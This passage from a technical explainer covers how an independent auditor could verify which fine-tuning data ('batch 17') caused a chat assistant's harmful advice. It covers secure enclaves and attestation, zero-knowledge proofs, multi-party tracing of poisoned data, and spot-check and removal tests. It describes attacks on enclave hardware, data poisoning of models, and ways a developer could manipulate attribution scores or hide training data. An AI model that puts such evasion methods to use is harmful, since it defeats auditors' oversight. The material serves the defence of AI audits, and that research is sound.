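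Attribution on a large model also needs GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protected area to them. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and each GPU, and between GPUs. But the processor's enclave configures the GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025), so an attacker who breaks into the enclave can reach the GPU too.

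The auditor still has to know what is running inside. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it. These hashes, called measurements, cover the firmware, the operating system and the audit program.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in its report.
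3. The auditor supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
5. The auditor and the company each compare the measurements with the ones they expect. If these match, they encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them, and send them.

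If the company had changed one line of the program, the measurement would differ and the auditor would send nothing.

A measurement shows which program is running, but not what it does. Both sides therefore need the source code and a build process that always produces an identical file, so that they can calculate the expected measurement themselves. They also have to check that the program is safe. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the attestation.

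Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret. Trask and colleagues say that enclaves don't remove the need for trust, but that the machine's host and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a user.

### An attribution audit inside an enclave

An audit of batch 17 could run in an enclave at a data centre that neither side controls. The table shows what each side would load into the enclave and what the enclave would output.

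| Item | Who provides it | What happens inside | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution program | Both sides, after agreeing on it | The hardware measures it at start-up | The measurement |
| Weights of the assistant that gave the bad advice | Company | The program hashes them | The hash |
| All fine-tuning conversations, as tokenised | Company | The program hashes them, then computes their gradients | One hash for the whole list |
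| 50 harmful answers and 50 harmless ones | Auditor | The program hashes them, then computes their gradients | The hash |
| Scores | The program | The program adds them up by batch | Total, average and number of conversations for each coded batch |

The program first compares the hashes of the weights and conversations with those the company handed over after training, and stops if they differ. This prevents a dishonest company from making its machine print the expected hashes, which it could do in developer-run queries. When the calculation finishes, the enclave signs a statement linking the batch scores to the hashes of all the inputs. It then shuts down, which destroys the memory key and leaves the gradients unreadable.

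*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting such statements in a public log. If the company also served its assistant from an enclave, users could check that the model answering them was the one audited. Otherwise, the auditor has to confirm in another way that the weights are from the right version, such as by running the original prompts inside the enclave and checking whether the model repeats the bad advice.

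The company may not want to show the auditor code that reveals the assistant's architecture, and the auditor may not want to show the company code that reveals what it suspects. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on every program being made of basic operations that aren't secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Either side can black out parts of its code, and software in the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

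The list doesn't stop hidden code from leaking information through the results, so the two sides should also limit the size of the results. The code could hide about one character in each three-digit number, so 20 batch totals could leak only about 20 characters, compared with about 5,000 for separate scores for every conversation in batch 17. Small outputs can still reveal something about the data, so the company might add noise to the totals, as with developer-run queries.

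### What the pilots ran

OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

The whole process took 28 minutes, but moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the calculation and approving it, even though everyone was on the same call. An attribution audit with several rounds of questions would need this approval for each round, and the code to approve would be longer.

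Schnabl and colleagues built a more complete system in 2025 but ran it on ordinary processors, because the Amazon enclaves they used had no GPUs. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, about 100 times slower than the uncompressed model on a GPU, which generated 202.

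The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference (running a trained model on a GPU), but its own prices suggest a ratio of about 48. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, where the same output cost $2.61. Newer hardware has made both ratios outdated. Asad and Grunseid found that enclaves with Nvidia's B200 GPUs slowed inference by only about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well.

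The first test with confidential assets on both sides came in 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (27 August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. One tester, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, had never run on any model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

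Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their technical report. Gemini's software included proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace with open ones, so the outsiders could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical file. In addition, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

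Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. This arrangement may be enough to keep test prompts from leaking into training data by accident. It would be less reassuring in the batch 17 dispute, where the auditor has to allow for the possibility that the company wants to mislead it.

In another test, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used enclaves from Tinfoil to run GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and record some of its internal activations. Tinfoil, which sells the enclaves, published a post about the test, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

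The protection made this 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% in normal use. Most of the difference arose because the recording tool turns off a shortcut that sends the GPU many instructions at once, so each instruction must cross the encrypted link separately.

### What attribution would add

All these pilots ran prompts through a model, and none computed attribution. Pour Demain came closest, but it recorded only activations, not the error signals also needed to compute a gradient. Its proposed design includes gradients with respect to a model's input, but attribution requires gradients with respect to the weights.

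The hardware can handle backward passes, since models have been trained on it and training consists largely of backward passes. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, trained models on eight B200 GPUs in one machine with and without the protection. They measured speed but did not test security.

| Model | Time per step without protection | Time per step with protection | Slowdown |
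|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, mainly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, with only some active for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at normal speed. These results also show that enclaves can now use several GPUs at once, which Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 they could not do.

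Large models may still need more than one machine. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each if the program processes the gradients one layer at a time. In protected mode, GPUs in different machines can't exchange data directly and must send it through the CPUs, which is slower. If the model fits in one machine, an auditor can avoid this problem by giving each machine a copy of the model and a share of the training examples, since the program computes each example's gradient separately. Bigger models would need clusters of enclaves, which Trask, Messing and colleagues name as their next step. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages within such clusters could reveal proprietary details.

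Batch 17 and the rest of the fine-tuning set would fit easily in an enclave's memory, but a pretraining corpus would not. The program has to read it from ordinary disks, where the company could change a document between one reading and the next. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, deal with this by hashing each record as it enters protected memory and adding the result to a running total. If three records have hashes of 5, 8 and 4, the total is 17 in whatever order the program reads them. Replacing the second record with one whose hash is 9 changes the total to 18. (A real system uses enormous numbers and a way of combining them that makes it impractical to find a substitute with the same total.)

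This method counts repeats but ignores order, so it would suit influence functions, which use only the final weights. An attribution method that follows each step of training also needs proof of the order. In tests on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, the system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

Moving the data should take hours at most. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted link to each GPU. At that speed, TrackStar's 87 terabytes of compressed gradients would take about 2.4 hours over one link, or 18 minutes over eight, though the disks may well be slower than the links. Checkpoints can be just as large. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the weights and both of Adam's averages take up 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so saving them at each of 1,000 steps would produce 84 terabytes.

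The main obstacle is therefore that nobody has built and tested the attribution software for an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) says something similar about deep access in general: the underlying hardware is ready for use, but the layer through which evaluators would study a model's internals still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use.

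### Attacks on the hardware

Secure enclaves are still vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker attaches a device to the server's memory and extracts secrets from enclaves. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, and a full fix requires changes to the hardware.

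TEE.fail also recovered a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). An attacker with such a key could sign a report for a program that never ran in an enclave, so the auditor could no longer trust the results.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents a software-only attack from May 2026. The attack extracts a root secret that one generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its signing keys. Someone who has the secret can make an outdated machine appear up to date, which undermines the common safeguard of rejecting machines whose attestation shows outdated firmware.

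Physical attacks matter most when the company hosts the enclave, because it has access to the machine and a reason to interfere. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. The auditor should therefore insist on an independent data centre, reject processor types known to have been broken, and ask the operator to confirm which machine ran the audit.

Running the audit on two manufacturers' hardware would make the results harder to fake but the weights easier to steal, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. The company would have to break both systems to fake matching results, while a thief would have to break only one to get the weights. The second system could instead run the same program on an open model. This would avoid exposing the company's weights twice, but it would check only the program, not the result for batch 17.

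### Genuine files and false records

An attestation shows which files the program used, but not whether they are the assistant's real training data. If the company leaves the wellness forum out of the list before committing to it, the enclave will correctly hash the incomplete list and compute the scores from it. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, includes the same objection, that parties who submit their own data can easily tamper with it beforehand.

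An auditor could run tests for missing data, such as Proof-of-Training-Data, inside the enclave. A better option for future models is to train them there. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can sign a statement that a given set of data, a starting model and a training program produced a given set of weights. In a later audit, the auditor's program would only have to check that it had received the same data and weights. Fine-tuning inside an enclave would be practical at the slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured.

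Auditors would also need to check the starting model. A company could train on the forum posts first, present the result as its ordinary pretrained model, and then fine-tune it on the declared conversations inside the enclave. The statement would be accurate, but the forum's influence would be hidden in the starting weights. To rule this out, the company would have to start from a published model or provide a similar statement for every earlier stage of training.

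Even after an assistant has given bad advice, an auditor could check the record of its fine-tuning by repeating the process inside a secure enclave, which would keep the conversations and weights private.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, developed a system called ZkAudit that applies this to training and then to audits:

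1. The company publishes hashes that commit it to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of training, so the company can't arrange the examples to suit itself.
3. The company trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. For each step, it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed examples.
4. It publishes a hash of the final weights along with the proofs.
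5. An auditor sends any function of the data and weights, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed files.

Unlike an attested query, the proofs in the third step show that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. If the auditor knows that those weights belong to the assistant, the company can't leave the forum out of the committed data. But the proofs don't show where an example came from or whether somebody poisoned it, so they wouldn't confirm that the contractor wrote batch 17. The method also reveals the model's architecture.

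All this is expensive because the company has to turn every operation into equations between whole numbers. Take rounding the fraction a/c to the nearest whole number, b. The company supplies b and a remainder r, and proves that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7/2, the left side is 2 × 7 + 2 = 16. With b = 4 and r = 0, the right side is 2 × 2 × 4 + 0 = 16, so 3.5 rounds to 4. Always rounding down would be simpler, but it lowered accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. A training step contains a very large number of such operations.

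Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers called MobileNets and on a simple film recommender. With the largest MobileNet, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. The proof was about 9 kilobytes, and anyone could check it in a hundredth of a second. Accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 percentage points of normal training.

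A complete audit showing that none of 1,020 training images closely resembled a copyright owner's work cost $108. A counterfactual audit of the recommender, which tests how its suggestions would change if its inputs were different, cost $8,456 because it involved proving two training runs. This second audit has the same form as retraining the assistant without batch 17 and comparing the two versions' advice.

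The method is far from working on an assistant. The larger MobileNet does about 300 million multiplications to process an image, while a 7-billion-parameter model does about 3.5 trillion to process a 500-token conversation, nearly 12,000 times as many. If the proving time grew in proportion, one training step on one conversation would take over six days even at the lowest precision, and one pass through the 5,000 conversations of batch 17 would take about 88 years. The company could reduce this time by dividing the work among many machines and using newer proof systems, but it would also have to prove the steps of AdamW, which is more complicated than the plain SGD that ZkAudit covers.

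### Tracing bad data among several servers

Secure multi-party computation keeps data private by splitting it among several servers, none of which can read it alone. Suppose three servers need to add the secret numbers 7 and 5. The owner of the 7 splits it at random into 12, −9 and 4, and the owner of the 5 splits it into −3, 6 and 2. Each server adds the two pieces it receives, giving 9, −3 and 6. These add up to 12, but no server has seen either secret. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and division and square roots require many more.

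*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique for attribution itself. In the paper's scenario, several hospitals or firms train a model together without showing one another their data. If the model later makes a suspicious mistake, they want to know whose data caused it.

UTrace works much like TracIn. At chosen checkpoints during training, it stores a shortened gradient for each example, using only the last layer or two of the network. When a mistake turns up, it computes that input's gradient q at the same checkpoints and scores each training example z:

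score(z) = Σ ηc × (qc · gc) ÷ (‖qc‖ × ‖gc‖)

Here gc is the example's gradient at checkpoint c, and ηc is the learning rate. TracIn uses the unnormalized dot product. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients prevents an example from ranking highly just because its gradient is large.

Each data owner's score is the average score of their k highest-scoring examples, with k = 32 in many of the tests. Averaging over all of an owner's examples would hide an attacker who poisons one example in a thousand. A lower k may miss some of the poisoned examples, while a higher k includes harmless data. The system reports scores only for owners, because scores for single examples could reveal who is in the data.

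An older method, Camel, approximately removes each owner's data from the model and checks whether the mistake goes away. It works poorly when several owners hold similar bad data, for the same reason leave-one-out fails with near-copies. UTrace doesn't have this weakness, because an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it others hold.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace mainly on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with ten data owners, one to four of whom were malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that UTrace would rarely accuse an innocent owner. Against a simple planted trigger, UTrace caught at least 95% of the malicious owners and wrongly accused at most 0.02% of the others. It did much worse against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled images, catching half of the malicious owners when there was only one at a time and none when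 there were four.

In the Witches' Brew tests, a malicious data owner always ranked first. The ranking helps an auditor who already knows that somebody poisoned the data. But some owner ranks first even when nobody has poisoned it, so the company would need a stricter test before publicly blaming a contractor.

The running time depends on how much the server operators trust one another. Preparing the stored gradients took 374 hours when operators were assumed to follow the protocol but might try to read private data, and 1,372 hours with protection against operators who break the protocol. Each trace then took under a minute or under four minutes, respectively, on a local network. With simulated long-distance network delays, the times rose to nearly two hours and just over six hours. These figures are for a classifier with about 11 million weights and exclude the private training run that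 comes first.

UTrace's setting also differs from an audit. It assumes that attackers control only a minority of the servers, so a company and an auditor who distrust each other would need other organisations to run some of them. Because the company has already trained its assistant alone, the servers would also have to accept whatever data it supplied.

### Trust, cost and scale compared

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof (ZkAudit) | Multi-party computation (UTrace) |
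|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chip's manufacturer, the guards at the data centre and the software inside | The cryptography | The cryptography, and that most of the servers are honest |
| Evidence that the data trained the model | Only if training ran in an enclave | Yes | Only if training ran under the same protection |
| Measured cost | Training 11% to 24% slower on eight GPUs | $108 to check 1,020 images; $8,456 for an audit with two training runs | 374 to 1,372 hours of preparation, then under four minutes per trace on a local network |
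| Largest model tested | 744 billion parameters when recording activations; about 43 billion in training | Small image classifiers and a film recommender | An image classifier with about 11 million weights |
| Attribution tested | No | No, but it can prove a comparison between two training runs | Yes, by data owner |

Only secure enclaves are practical for chat assistants today, although they require more trust than the cryptographic methods. Those methods are better suited to small models, such as a medical image classifier that several hospitals train together. With either approach, the auditor also needs evidence that the attribution method works on the kind of model being audited, because a correctly signed or proved calculation can still rank the wrong batch of training data first.

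## Testing whether reported attribution scores are right

Even if the files are genuine and the program was run honestly, the scores for batch 17 may be wrong. The method may be inaccurate, or the company may have chosen the method, the harmful answers or the training settings because they gave a convenient result. To check the scores, an auditor has to compare them with evidence from outside the calculation, usually by retraining the model on different data.

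### How far people can move the scores

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied a dishonest party that trains a model and then correctly applies influence functions to genuine data. The models were simple classifiers (logistic regressions) that used image features from a larger network. The party tried to move one randomly chosen training image to the top of the influence ranking. Depending on the dataset, it succeeded for 64% to 88% of images while losing at most 3% in accuracy, and for up to 94% with a larger loss. In a separate test, tampering with scores meant to make a model fairer changed a standard measure of unfairness by up to 16%.

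Inventing the scores outright is riskier. Yadav and colleagues show that for logistic regression, an auditor who can supply test inputs can detect invented scores without seeing the training data, because genuine scores follow a mathematical pattern. They also prove that some training examples can't reach the top of the ranking under any model. They suggest two possible defences against tampering, zero-knowledge proofs that training was honest and a check that it reached a minimum of the loss, though even honest training of a language model rarely reaches one.

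Suppliers can also tamper with scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers data suppliers whose pay depends on how often their examples rank among the most influential. A dishonest supplier could increase its share of the payments to between 1.85 and 6.44 times what it would otherwise have been. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-18, plus NanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where the share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%, or 2.63 times the original.

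A developer can shift attribution even when an independent party has the authentic data and real weights and chooses the method. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NanoGPT, with payments to authors based on attribution scores. Changing only the post-training cut the authors' share of the payments by 62.5% under TRAK and by 16.7% under LoGra, a compressed form of influence functions. An AI judge found that the model's text still resembled the authors' work, but the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of unseen text by those authors fell from 68% to 48%, so it had lost something of value.

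These models are far smaller than a commercial assistant, and nobody in these studies tried to shift blame for harmful advice. But the auditor in Keating and colleagues' scenario has about as much access as an independent auditor could hope to get, and gradient-based scores alone would have misled that auditor. The batch 17 audit therefore needs some tests that measure the data's effect directly.

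### Predicting what retraining will do

In the simplest test, the auditor picks random subsets of the fine-tuning data, uses the scores to predict how strongly a model trained on each would favour the bad advice, then trains those models and compares the results with the predictions. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) works this way but measures only how closely the predicted ranking of the subsets matches the actual one, so it would not change if the company halved every score.

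Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, use the size of the errors instead. They assume a linear attribution model, in which each example contributes a fixed amount:

predicted output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here a₁ is the first example's score, and x₁ is 1 if the subset includes that example and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose three examples have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. For a subset with only the first and third, the prediction is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the retrained model's output is 0.3, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Averaging the squared errors over many random subsets gives the error of the whole set of scores.

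Measuring this average to within ε takes about 1/ε² retrainings, however many training examples there are. But a low error doesn't show that the scores are good. In Karchmer and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company reports scores with an error of 0.22 and the auditor confirms that figure, but another set of scores might have an error of 0.022. A company that pays suppliers according to their scores could know the better set but report half of each score, which would halve what it pays them. It could also slightly raise the scores of suppliers it favours.

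An error of 0.22 could also be the lowest that any scores could achieve. If the examples interact strongly, so that one conversation matters only when another is present, no formula that adds up scores will predict well. The auditor therefore needs to know how far the reported scores' error is above the lowest achievable error.

### Finding the lowest possible error

Karchmer and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error without finding the scores that achieve it, using an algorithm that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022. The algorithm divides the average squared output over random subsets into parts: B₀ for the constant part of the output, B₁ for examples acting separately, B₂ for interactions between pairs, and so on. A linear formula with a constant term can account for B₀ and B₁ but not for the interactions, so the lowest possible error is B₂ + B₃ + … .

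To separate these parts, the auditor uses pairs of subsets with a controlled overlap. The second subset starts as a copy of the first. For each example, the auditor then decides again at random whether to include it, but only with probability 1 − ρ. So the subsets are identical if ρ = 1 and unrelated if ρ = 0. The auditor trains a model on each subset and multiplies the two outputs. Over many pairs, the average product is

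h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Suppose the average is 0.100 at ρ = 0, 0.131 at ρ = 0.1, 0.164 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.500 at ρ = 1. The quadratic curve through the first three points has B₀ = 0.1 and B₁ = 0.3, so the lowest possible error is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1. Reported scores with an error of 0.12 would be close to this minimum, while scores with an error of 0.30 would not.

This test takes about 1/ε³ retrainings because the auditor has to measure small differences between averages precisely. An auditor could do all the retraining alone, but Karchmer and colleagues reduce the auditor's share by having the developer train most of the models.

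### The spot-checking protocol

The two sides exchange only two messages:

1. The auditor draws up a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets of the training data, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking. The company receives the list and seeds but doesn't know which subsets the auditor has marked.
2. The company computes its attribution scores, trains a model on every subset on the list, and returns the scores and all the models' weights.
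3. The auditor repeats the marked training runs and stops if any result doesn't match.
4. If they all match, the auditor uses the company's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
5. The auditor trains about 1/ε² more models on other random subsets and uses them to measure the error of the reported scores.
6. The auditor accepts the scores if their error is close enough to the lowest possible one.

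Karchmer and colleagues prove two guarantees, with a small failure probability δ that the auditor chooses. Completeness means that if both sides follow the protocol and the company reports the best possible scores, the auditor accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that if the gap is larger than ε, the auditor accepts the scores with probability at most δ, even if the company cheats and has unlimited computing power.

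Soundness holds because the company gains little from a few false models and will probably get caught if it submits many. Karchmer and colleagues prove that fewer than roughly 1/ε false models can't distort the estimated lowest error enough to matter. With ε = 0.1, the list has about 1,000 subsets. If ten models are false, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 checks have a 95% chance.

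The table leaves out constant factors and the effect of δ, so it is useful for comparing costs but not for budgeting an audit.

| ε | Auditor's retrainings without interaction (1/ε³) | Auditor's retrainings with interaction (1/ε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Halving ε multiplies the number of models the auditor must train by four with interaction and by eight without it. In both cases, the number of models doesn't depend on the number of training examples, although each model takes longer to train on a larger dataset. The auditor can use the same models for all fifty harmful answers, and the number of models required grows only slowly with the number of answers.

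The protocol would also reject poor scores that the company had computed correctly from unrepresentative subsets of the data, because it tests the scores by their predictions. Cryptographic proofs usually can't detect this problem.

### What this would mean for a chat assistant

Karchmer and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and the protocol is too expensive to use on a frontier model. An independent auditor could hardly afford one pretraining run, let alone a hundred. The company would have to train even more models, about 1,000 at ε = 0.1, and also compute its scores. Karchmer and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained three million small image classifiers to calculate scores for one dataset.

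These tests are more realistic for fine-tuning. If each fine-tuning run takes an hour, the auditor's spot checks and error test at ε = 0.1 would take about 200 hours, or just over eight days on one machine. The company's 1,000 runs would take about two days on twenty machines. The constant factors could make both times several times longer.

The auditor would need the agreed training set, the code and the pretrained model, which are the assets the company most wants to protect. The auditor would also receive the weights of every model the company trained. Both sides could do the work in a secure enclave. But the protocol does not check whether the training set is complete, so it would not reveal a forum that the company had left out.

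The proofs also assume that the same data and seed always give the same model. In practice they may not, so Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or final losses within a tolerance.

An honest company could also fail the test, because the auditor would reject its scores if they came from influence functions and were far from the best possible scores. A failure therefore shows that the scores are poor but doesn't establish that anyone cheated.

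Accurate predictions for random subsets don't guarantee an accurate total for a batch, which is a more serious problem for this dispute. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1, each subset includes every conversation with a probability of one half, and the company adds 0.0001 to the best possible score of each of batch 17's 5,000 conversations. The batch's total rises by 0.5, which is a large change on this scale. But the gap rises by only 5,000 × 0.0001² = 0.00005, because a random subset includes about half of the batch and the small errors mostly cancel. To detect this, the auditor would need an ε below 0.00005, which would require about 400 million retrainings.

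The auditor can avoid the problem by scoring each batch as a single item, so that adding 0.1 to one batch's score raises the gap by 0.1² = 0.01. But if the fine-tuning set has only 20 batches, leaving each one out in turn is simpler. This takes 105 runs, five without each batch and five with all of them, and directly measures the effect of leaving out each batch. The protocol is more useful with thousands of separate items to score, as when a company pays many small suppliers.

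### Removal tests

In a removal test, the company first predicts how much the bad advice would decline if certain conversations were removed from the training data. The auditor then chooses which conversations to remove, and the company retrains the assistant without them. The auditor should make this choice because a company would pick the tests it expects to pass. The removed conversations should include some that the company scored low.

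Nautiyal used such a test to confirm the cause of the nonsense-word habit planted through reinforcement learning. Retraining without the rewarded attempts cut the share of test prompts that triggered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different seeds. Removing the same number of random attempts did not change that share in any run. Without this control, an auditor who saw a drop after removing batch 17 could not tell whether removing any 5,000 conversations would have had the same effect.

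The auditor should also test combinations. Suppose the company's retraining gives these results:

| Data left out | Test prompts that produce the bad advice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Batch 17 | 38% |
| Batch 9 | 37% |
| Batches 17 and 9 | 6% |
| 5,000 random conversations from other batches | 40% |

Here either batch is enough to cause most of the bad advice. Removing only batch 17 would make it look nearly harmless, and blaming it alone would be just as misleading.

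Chance differences between runs can easily hide an effect. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their seeds produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the assistant varied this much, the company would need about 32 runs with batch 17 and 32 without it for a true drop of 15 points to be twice its standard error. Using the same seeds for both groups might reduce the number of runs needed if runs with the same seed tend to score high or low together.

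Since the company does the retraining, it could lie about the results. The auditor can borrow Karchmer and colleagues' idea and secretly choose some runs to repeat. If the company falsifies 5 of 30 runs, an auditor who repeats 6 at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one false run.

Removal tests take too much computation to check large numbers of individual scores. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses them on only four generated texts, retraining without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples for each. It does this to validate a less compute-intensive test used by Chang and colleagues, which trains the finished model a little more on the top-ranked examples. An auditor could use this extra-training test widely and confirm a few results by removal. But the extra-training test shows how an example would affect the model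 now, which may differ from how it affected the model during training.

### Do the scores survive another training run?

A company's attribution scores may rank training examples differently from one training run to the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only which of two images came first. One image's scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn were high when the network saw the image early and much lower when it saw the image later.

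This variation may not be an error. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that researchers often confuse the data's average effect over reshuffled runs with each example's effect on a particular model. The company blamed batch 17 for the behaviour of one assistant, so the scores should reflect the order in which that assistant saw the data. But the company also retrained without the batch and presented this as a fix, which assumes that the batch would have a similar effect in a new run. Karchmer and colleagues' guarantee has a related limit. It applies to a fixed random seed, so passing their test wouldn't show that the scores hold for other seeds.

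Averaging over runs can hide differences between batches. For example, removing batch 9 might always reduce the bad advice by 1 percentage point, while removing batch 17 reduces it by 10 points in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both have an average effect of 1 point. Batch 9 matters more to someone who will retrain once, and batch 17 to someone worried about an occasional very bad model. Panda and colleagues use a similar example to argue that no single average can rank influence when training is random.

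Their alternative asks how easily a statistical test could tell runs that included the data from runs that didn't. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where α and β are the rates of the test's two kinds of error: deciding that the data was absent when it was present, and the reverse. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the test is guessing and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2. Estimating this directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues approximate it from gradients at many points in a single run.

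One experiment compared the attribution method f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with three different seeds. The standard deviation of an example's score across the three runs, relative to its average, was 64% lower with f-INE. But the main experiments used 100 checkpoints, and accuracy declined with fewer, so an auditor could use f-INE only if the company had saved many checkpoints or could repeat the training run.

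For batch 17, the company could repeat the original fine-tuning with several seeds and report the batch's rank each time. If the batch ranks first in nine runs out of ten, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of seed, but if it ranks first in only three, the company should not have blamed the contractor based on one run.

### Planting a cause the auditor already knows

Stable scores can still be wrong. An auditor can measure a method's accuracy by testing it on a case with a known answer. Yu and colleagues did this with invented facts because retraining large models to check attribution costs too much. Panda and colleagues used opinions, adding 50 biased instructions and responses about Joe Biden, and another 50 about abortion, to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers on both subjects became more negative. When f-INE ranked all the training examples by their influence on the answers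 about Biden, the top 20% contained over 60% of the planted examples about him, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance.

The auditor has to make sure the test isn't too easy. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary keyword search did well because each invented function or rule had distinctive words. In *DataDignity*, a trained ranking model recovered 77% to 78% of the right sources in the top ten on plain questions, but replacing words with synonyms cut this to between 24% and 57%, depending on the language model under study.

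The batch 17 audit could plant test examples in a copy of the fine-tuning set, so that they never affect the public assistant. The auditor might add 200 conversations that tell patients to skip physiotherapy and 200 that give sensible advice on when to stop it. The company would then fine-tune a model on the enlarged set, confirm that it has learned the bad advice, and apply the attribution method it used on batch 17. If the sensible conversations rank as high as the harmful ones, the method probably can't distinguish examples that caused the bad advice from examples that only share its topic. Its finding against batch 17 would then be weak evidence, since that batch might also contain sensible advice on stopping a medicine.

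Passing this test would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the planted cause is concentrated in 200 similar conversations. The real cause may be many weak influences scattered across the data, or it may lie in pretraining.

### Checks on smaller models

If the behaviour might come from pretraining, the company could run the retraining tests on smaller models built with the same recipe, which would be cheaper but still expensive. Even if each small model took only 1/175 of the large model's training compute, like the 57-million-parameter models in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, 200 retrainings would take about 1.1 times as much compute as training the large model once (200 ÷ 175). A frontier developer could perhaps afford that for an important dispute, but an auditor could not.

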